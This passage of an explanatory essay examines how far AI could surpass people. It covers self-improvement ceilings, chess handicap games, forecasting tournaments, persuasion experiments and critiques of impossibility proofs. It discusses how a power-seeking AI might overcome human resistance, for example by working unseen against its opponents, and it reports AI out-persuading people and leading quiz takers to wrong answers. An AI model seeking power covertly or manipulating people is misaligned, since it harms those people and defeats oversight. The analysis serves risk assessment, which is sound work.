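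These comparisons show how much computing is possible, but not how intelligent a machine would be. Carlsmith points out that a computer also needs enough memory, fast connections and suitable software, which may be very hard to create. But the physical limits on computing clearly do not keep machines at the human level.

### Six ceilings on self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, generation after generation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists six ceilings that could end it:

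- Intelligence itself: even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose an unbalanced game and could not predict every chaotic system.
- Resources: our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching others would be slow. The best mind that one star can power may be less intelligent than one that uses a whole galaxy.
- Hardware: the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
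- Algorithms: the best possible neural network may use its computing far less well than some other design would.
- Training data: some knowledge is missing from the available data, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words.
- The starting system: the first AI in the chain may have weaknesses that stop progress before any of the other ceilings matter.

Ord observes that people often tacitly assume self-improvement would continue to the first ceiling, so they imagine a mind that is perfectly rational or knows everything. If self-improvement stopped at one of the other ceilings, different starting systems might end up at different levels.

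The ceilings on hardware, algorithms and data are practical limits, which a new invention by people or by the AI itself could raise. A self-improving AI could also run out of ways to tell whether a change was an improvement. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers. Developers can easily score a proof or a computer program, but they have no comparable test for general intelligence above the human level. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance on other tasks may level off.

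### How a ceiling bends the curve

Economists often describe growth that feeds on itself with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is some measure of the AI's ability, $t$ is time, $k$ sets the overall speed, and $r$ describes how strongly ability speeds up further progress. If $r$ is 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If $r$ is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite at a definite date. For example, with $r = 2$, $k = 1$ and a starting ability of 1, the solution is

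$$A = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

Ability is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it becomes infinite at time 1, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real one. Researchers use such equations for the period before some limit takes effect.

To include a limit, Ord subtracts a damping term that is tiny at first and grows faster than the rest. For exponential growth the equation becomes

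$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, damping removes 1% of the growth. At half the ceiling it removes half, and at the ceiling it removes all of it. The result is an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Faster-than-exponential growth can level off in the same way. The damping might come from a lack of further improvements to find, or from the difficulty of managing an ever more complex system, which could stop progress well before the system was as good as possible.

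The equation does not specify how high the ceiling $K$ is. If $K$ were a million times the human level on some scale, an AI at 10,000 times the human level would still be improving at 99% of the undamped rate. Naam's model of self-improvement also has a ceiling above the human level.

### Why the length of each round matters

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but building a new AI takes time. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. Suppose each round doubles the speed of AI researchers, so the next round takes half as long. If the first round takes two years, the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Ray Solomonoff proposed this model in 1985.

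Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and speed rises 32-fold in just under four years. From then on, each round takes a month. Only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability can never become infinite. If every round multiplies ability by the same factor $g$ and lasts $T_{\min}$, then

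$$A(t) = A_0 \, g^{\,t/T_{\min}}$$

where $A_0$ is the ability when rounds reach their minimum length and $t$ is the time since then. This is exponential growth. Ability would grow more slowly if each round added only a fixed amount, and faster than exponentially if the factor kept rising, but it would remain finite in both cases.

It seems very likely that a round of self-improvement has a minimum length. According to Ord, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but he doubts that this alone could lead very far. Experiments also take time. He therefore considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while rounds got shorter, continue exponentially once they reached their minimum length, and finally level off at a ceiling.

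Exponential growth can still be extremely fast. In the example with a one-month minimum, speed rises another 4,096-fold in the following year. Ord also warns that self-improvement could be dangerous without any change in the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks growth would slow much earlier. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and gives four reasons to expect slower growth.

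One reason self-improvement could slow is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and the industry kept improving chips at the same pace only by spending far more money and effort. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject and not from who studies it.

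Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers are much easier to add than human ones. A company could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by interrupting other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. Adding researchers does not make ideas easier to find, so the outcome depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) tests this by whether doubling research effort at least doubles software performance. It reports that this has generally been true in the past, and gives a roughly even chance that AI working on its own software would cause accelerating progress.

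Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks. Building factories and power supplies would slow AI's self-improvement, as would slow experiments. If such steps take up a tenth of the process, speeding up everything else can make it at most ten times faster. This is a strong argument against unlimited acceleration, similar to Ord's point about a minimum generation time. But Ord considers a tenfold speed-up dangerous.

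Physical constraints are the third reason. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing more of them together causes overheating, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He concludes that hardware progress will slow. That may well happen, but chips could still become more than a million times as efficient before reaching Landauer's limit, and software can improve without smaller transistors.

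His last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power brought at most linear gains in performance.

Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this argument. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so leads of 400, 800 and 1,200 points mean odds of 10, 100 and 1,000 to one. The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and neither scale is obviously the correct measure of intelligence. The evidence Thorstad cites therefore does not show that the gains were small, although it does show that achieving them through more computing alone takes a large amount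 of computing.

Thorstad is more convincing when he examines opposing arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that greater intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, but supported this with only one example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Nick Bostrom assumed that improvement gets easier as systems become more capable. His evidence was that chips had improved steadily with roughly constant effort, but in fact the effort had risen enormously.

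Thorstad has good grounds to reject confident predictions of a long, accelerating explosion. But a shorter one could still take AI past human ability, and he concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He compares AI with world population, which a 1960 model projected would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, but the population still rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to more than 8 billion today.

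### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought tried to estimate how far AI could improve if regulation and other human constraints did not slow it down. They measured progress in effective compute, which counts a tenfold improvement in software the same as ten times as many chips.

| What improves | Room for progress, in tenfold steps |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
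| Efficiency of chips | about 2 with current technology, about 6 near Landauer's limit |
| Number of chips | about 5 with energy captured on Earth, about 9 more with all the Sun's energy |

The estimate for chip numbers assumes that AI could use 100 times its current share of electricity, and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as people capture today. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or about five tenfold steps. Adding the gains from software and efficiency brings the total to roughly 24 tenfold steps without leaving Earth.

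The software estimate starts from the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs while a person grows up. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues expected that training GPT-6 would take about 10^29. If each of those operations was as useful as one of the brain's, people would learn 100,000 times more efficiently than GPT-6, which leaves room for at least five tenfold improvements. Davidson and colleagues then added four to twelve more, because people study for only a small part of their lives and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible way to learn. The total is between 9 and 17 tenfold improvements, with a midpoint of 13.

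They call this a rough note, and the software figure is its weakest part. If 10^26 operations were enough for a model that could do what a person can, the first part of the calculation would give two steps instead of five. The other steps depend on an untested judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be. They also warn that progress could slow long before it reached these limits.

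Even a small part of this room for improvement could matter a great deal. According to Forethought, GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute in training as GPT-2. Those five or six tenfold increases took AI from barely coherent text to useful answers about science and law. Another six would use less than half of the estimated room for improvement in software alone. Nobody can predict what capabilities they would bring, because the same increase in compute may help much more with some tasks than with others.

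Chess programs running on an ordinary phone already beat the world champion, even though the phone's chip uses more than a million times as much energy per operation as Landauer's limit requires.

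## Contests, forecasting and persuasion

Chess also provides the best measurements of how much an advantage in skill is worth against an opponent. An AI that tried to gain power would face human resistance and would probably start with far fewer resources than its opponents. Handicap games show how much material a stronger player can give up and still win. Forecasting tournaments and persuasion experiments compare AI with trained people at two skills that matter outside games.

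### What a rating lead is worth

Chess federations use a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It predicts a player's results from the difference between two ratings:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ is the player's rating, $R_B$ is the opponent's, and $E$ is the player's expected score per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If the ratings are equal, $E$ is 1/2.

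This is the formula behind the comparison of Magnus Carlsen with a leading chess program in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The program is 476 points ahead, so its expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-476/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.065} \approx 0.94$$

Gwern treats 94% as the program's chance of winning each game of a best-of-five match, which goes to the first player with three wins. Its chance of winning the match is

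$$0.94^3 \left(1 + 3 \times 0.06 + 6 \times 0.06^2\right) \approx 99.8\%$$

The three terms in brackets cover the matches in which Carlsen wins no game, one game and two games. The factors 3 and 6 are the numbers of possible orders in which his wins could come. Carlsen would win about one match in 500. In reality, many games between strong players are draws. A program that won 88% of its games and drew the rest would also score 94%, and Carlsen would never win a match against it.

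Smaller leads grow in the same way, as the table shows. It treats the expected score as the chance of winning each game.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game | Chance of winning a best-of-five match |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 63% |
| 100 | 64% | 75% |
| 200 | 76% | 91% |
| 400 | 91% | 99% |
| 476 | 94% | 99.8% |

A long series of contests therefore favours the more skilful side, even if each contest is fairly close. But the formula compares players who start with the same pieces.

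### Winning with fewer pieces

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, had it play strong humans without some of its own pieces to find out how much skill can make up for a worse start. An ordinary chess program looks for the best move against perfect replies, which helps little when perfect replies would beat any move. The developers therefore trained versions for handicap games. These versions keep the position complicated until the human overlooks something.

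Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an early success, an unofficial match in which the program started each game without a knight and still easily beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The program faced a harder test in November 2025, when 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem for games of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Most of them started a rook ahead, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which also gives results for blitz games, where each player has a few minutes.

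| Program's handicap | Time for each human | Human opponents | Program's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| Rook | mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players, mostly juniors | 1, 3, 1 |

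In Jerusalem the program ran on two home computers, played up to 12 games at once on one of them and moved at blitz speed. Humans with an extra rook still had to play almost perfectly to win. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

The time limit made a large difference. Playing without one rook, the program performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz, but only like one rated 2321 in the slow games. Its developers estimate that in slow games an international master (rated about 2400) would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster (about 2600) with an extra knight. Grandmaster Awonder Liang's results with an extra knight, reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), fit this pattern. Liang lost six of ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move and drew the other four. In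 four further games, he won one and drew three.

Leela Chess Zero begins to lose even at blitz when the handicap is large enough. Its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the program started without its queen and its opponent started without one knight. The organiser offered $300 to the first titled player who came out ahead over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes a player, the program scored more than 86% in the first 300 games against strong opponents, so he allowed an extra second a move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead. He won 20–14 after losing on his first day. Beating the program took more than 70 moves on average. The organiser expects its results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute the humans have.

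These games show that a big enough lead in skill can outweigh a big lead in material, but that the weaker player can remove much of this advantage with more time to think. People would be in a better position against a hostile AI if they had weeks to respond rather than minutes.

### How far chess resembles a real conflict

In chess, both players see the whole board, know the rules and know that they are playing. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, add that a chess program in training can return to an earlier position and try a different move. Nobody can replay a war or an election, which makes real-world strategy harder to learn than chess.

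Other differences between chess and real conflict could help either side. A player who is a rook down cannot buy another, but an AI that is short of money could earn some, and its opponents might not know it was working against them. But people own the computers and make the laws, and they can switch a machine off during a conflict, which the rules of chess do not allow.

People can also use AI themselves. Barak and Edelman recall that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero made programs stronger still, presumably because the human no longer added anything. Even so, a player can hold her own against a program by copying the moves of an equally strong one. AI tools could protect people in the same way if they were about as good as the hostile AI and people could rely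 on them.

### Does intelligence pay less over long horizons?

Barak and Edelman's case against an AI takeover depends largely on people having AI to help them. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking, marketing and parts of science. They distinguish between short-term and long-term AI. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design, while long-term AI pursues its own strategy over years. They argue that only long-term AI could plan a takeover, and that it would need a large advantage over people assisted by short-term AI.

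Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI would have an advantage in long-range planning, because they expect extra intelligence to help less there. Their main thought experiment compares two ways to run a company. An AI advisor might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human chief executive could follow the reasoning and check whether the share went up. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy that nobody could check along the way, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen for reasons that depend on an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in an unpredictable world, and they doubt that a company's board would trust one.

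Training is a further obstacle. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a long task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. About 35% of attempts reach the end of a 10-step task, but only 0.5% reach the end of a 50-step task, so the AI rarely learns what works.

Their Swedish data are men's scores on the army's entrance tests. The average is about 5 and the standard deviation about 2.

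| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 |

They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores. But the average score of chief executives at large companies is one that about a fifth of men exceed.

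AI Impacts suggested that charisma might explain these figures, and it thinks that people with narrow AI tools probably could not compete with a superintelligence. It adds that "horizon" should measure how complex or chaotic a system is as well as how far ahead the forecast is. The table also contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman's reading. Chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7, so cognitive ability may well matter more in the bigger jobs. All these scores come from people, so they can't show what an agent far outside the human range would do.

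Readers of the essay raised two more objections. The first is that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, so showing that most such plans fail is not enough. The second is that scientists also pursue long-range goals. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed the proof.

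Even if AI has a smaller lead in long-range strategy than in engineering, it could gain an advantage through a series of short tasks, such as breaking into computers. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to excel at such tasks, and their best reply is that people would have the same short-term tools for defence.

### Power and the tools people use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also think the contest would be between AI and people equipped with AI. They hold that power, not intelligence, makes an agent dangerous. Modern people have about the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of accumulated knowledge and technology. AI is another technology that can increase human power.

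On this view, many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. A company has to reorganise its work before it gains much from a new system, laws may forbid some uses, and users may find the system too unreliable. Narayanan gives the example of radiology in slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The profession is still expected to grow for decades, and Narayanan notes that this does not seem to be because radiologists do any particular thing better than AI.

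Radiology shows that skill alone does not bring power, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that seeks power, because a program that reads X-rays does not try to get around the rules that limit its use.

The slides also distinguish three kinds of limits on human ability. In chess, people fall short because they cannot calculate enough, but Narayanan's thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". In medical research, people lack knowledge that has to come from experiments. He presents writing as a task with intrinsic limits, where more computing power would not help much.

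He and Kapoor drew a testable prediction from this thesis. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. If they are right, AI's performance at both skills should level off near that of trained people.

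### AI against the best forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular tournaments between AI systems, or "bots", and people with excellent records on the site. For each question, it compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that actually happened:

$$S = 100 \ln \frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% chance and the professionals gave it 61%, the bots would score about −20.

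*FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 round, in which ten professionals and the bots answered the same 99 questions on subjects such as politics, business and the climate. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus formed the bot team from the ten bots with the best results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. Each team's forecast combined its members' forecasts, usually by taking the median.

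Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the newest scores, published on December 1, and the earlier ones:

| Round | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A gap of 0.26 points is like the difference between forecasts of 50% and 50.1%, and it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). With so few questions, a real difference of a few points in either direction could also go undetected. The best individual forecasters were still human in the summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

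Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that an AI system had matched them on this test. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several others had too. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

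This evidence is weaker than the Metaculus results. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The institute had listed this problem among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

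Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price, and that 442 had done worse. A program that just copied the price would therefore have ranked near the top.

Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he withdraws that judgement, though he now works with an AI forecasting company. He used to think that forecasting depended on a feel for how things tend to go, which people acquire by living. He now thinks people often rely on this feel because they lack time for a full analysis, while an AI can do in half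 an hour research that would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic from an Ethiopian government website to answer a single question.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has caught up with the best human teams without clearly beating them. But when they published it in the first half of 2025, the bots were 18 to 20 points behind, and about a year later the bots had closed nearly all of that gap. According to de Neufville, top human forecasters already use AI for research. The tie may therefore be between AI and people using AI, in which case the people added little.

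These results also don't test Barak and Edelman's claim about long horizons. The spring questions all resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly the shortest-term ones.

### AI against trained persuaders

Barak and Edelman also doubted that a superintelligence could manipulate people much better than other people can. They compared this to an adult trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy, where greater intelligence soon stops helping.

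Early experiments found AI roughly level with people. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* had 4,955 participants and found that political messages by GPT-4 rivalled those of human persuasion experts and did better on some issues. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people took part in short online debates. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, such as age and education, it was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of the pairings where the two were not equally persuasive.

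*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison, four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI, without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

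The researchers gave several of the human groups strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and had three weeks' notice.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
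| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to rely on information | 13 to 14 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

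The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of a human's messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

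Per word, the debaters were as persuasive as the AI, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are near the limit of persuasion. But in an ordinary text conversation the AI can write at full speed, and it is clearly better than trained people at changing opinions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest, which is harder to test ethically. The fourth experiment came a little closer to testing it. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, since people often give to charity of their own accord. In an online quiz,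 Claude Sonnet 3.5 led people to wrong answers more often than paid human persuaders did. But a wrong answer in a quiz does little harm, and no experiment has shown that an AI can talk people into something that would seriously harm them.

Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants again, typically 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI that needed lasting support would have to reach people first and then keep talking to them. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger by text. Human persuaders may do better face to face, or with friends, who may trust them more.

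### Are the gains levelling off?

The gains in persuasiveness from making language models larger began to shrink early. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 written messages from 24 models of very different sizes on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to have an advantage mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and a model that already does so every time cannot improve further in this respect.

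Other changes then made models more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers 76,977 people who talked with 19 models about 707 political positions. Extra training for persuasion made some models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by as much as 27%. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), conversations with the newest models moved opinions by 0.136 points on the survey's scale, compared with 0.059 points for real campaign advertisements. Older models had been about as persuasive as the advertisements.

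The link between claims and persuasion suggests that adding more claims will also bring diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 raised the AI's effect by about 4 points. If the pattern continued, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims in one conversation, and few people would read them all. The AI's effect was also about the same in all three opinion experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, although the set of models changed between them. The effect of quick text conversations with strangers may therefore be close to a ceiling. Nobody has yet measured what an AI could achieve over months of conversation with someone who trusts it.

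The forecasting bots' improvement between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance. This could mean that people and machines are both near the limit of forecasting accuracy, or that the bots are about to overtake the professionals. De Neufville favours the second explanation because the bots still make mistakes that developers could fix. Some can't open web pages that any person can read, and some are too confident in their reasoning.

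## Impossibility claims about today's AI systems and how they fared

Experiments can show that AI has stopped improving at a task, but not that it will never improve again. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that today's kinds of AI must fail at certain things. In proofs published in 2024 and 2025, they concluded that machine learning cannot produce human-like behaviour, and that language models will always give some false answers and cannot carry out or check long calculations. AI has advanced quickly since then, so we can compare these conclusions with what happened.

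### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in a realistic time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, and the examples contain no errors. Her goal is an algorithm that does slightly better than chance at choosing what a person might do:

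$$p \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon(n)$$

- $p$ is the probability that, in a situation drawn at random, the algorithm does something a person might do.
- $b$ is the number of possible behaviours, and $h$ is the number of those that people might show in the situation.
- $h/b$ is therefore the chance of picking a human behaviour at random.
- $n$ is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is the required margin over chance. It may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some fixed power, such as $1/n^2$.

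Suppose there are two possible behaviours, one of them human, and a situation takes 100 bits to describe. With a margin of $1/n^2$, an algorithm that is right 50.01% of the time is good enough. The proof that even this is too hard starts from another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. A source supplies strings of bits, each with the label 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Finding out which is true is NP-hard, as follows from a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara.
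2. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it examples from this source, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run the method many times and test each program it produces on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, the labels are predictable. If none does, they are not.
5. Ingenia's method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Unless such problems have fast solutions, she has no such method.

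Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a person in casual tests but behaves differently from one in a vast number of situations. They apply this conclusion to individual abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the mistake is in step 2. Ingenia needs a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof applies it to examples from any source. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn from every source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

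Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out things AI systems can already do. Every step of the proof still works if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would even imply that learning to sort light images from dark ones is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the sources to those that a fast program can imitate, but this still allows the output of cryptographic functions, which is designed to look random. They also argue that Ingenia works under ideal conditions, so a real engineer's task must be at least as hard as hers. Perfect data would make her task easier, but having to cope with every possible source makes it harder, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

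A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour exactly and show that it is hard to learn even for methods whose built-in assumptions suit it. Guerzhoy claims only that whether learning it is feasible remains an open question. As with protein folding, we can't infer much about the cases that occur in nature from the hardness of the whole class of problems.

### Must language models make things up?

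A language model hallucinates when it produces something false or nonsensical that looks plausible. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no training method can eliminate hallucination in a simplified world where every question has exactly one right answer, which some program can calculate. In the paper, a model counts as hallucinating if it still gets at least one answer wrong however much training it receives.

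The proof lists all the models and all the questions. It counts each stage of a model's training as a separate model. Suppose that the answers are numbers and that the lists begin like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Model 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Right answer | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The right answer to question 0 is one more than model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 is one more than model 1's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, and the list can include every model that anyone could run in practice.

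With a small change, every model makes infinitely many errors. The right answer to each question is now larger than any answer given to it by the models up to that point on the list, so question 1 has the answer 8 and question 2 has the answer 10. Model 0 is then wrong on every question, model 1 is wrong from question 1 onwards, and model 2 is wrong from question 2 onwards.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a world whose truths were chosen to contradict the models. Leike and Hutter used a similar trick when they designed an environment to punish AIXI. By this standard a pocket calculator also hallucinates, because its answer is wrong in an imaginary world where 2 + 2 is 5. So does a model that replies "I don't know" to everything, since that never counts as correct. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model has to state falsehoods.

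The theorem also doesn't limit how rare the errors can be. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains the problems people have with real models. Suppose that half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the 20th gets infinitely many questions wrong, but users see an error only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues add that another proof of inevitability, which uses the halting problem, relies on the same kind of construction.

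Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes from Xu and colleagues' theorem that a model needs outside help from databases and people because it cannot eliminate its own hallucinations. That is good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. A model connected to a database is also a program, so the same construction yields a world in which the combination is wrong.

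*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes a more realistic argument. New situations keep arising that past data do not cover, and a model may generalize wrongly to them. This is Hume's problem of induction, which affects people too.

### How much work a model does per answer

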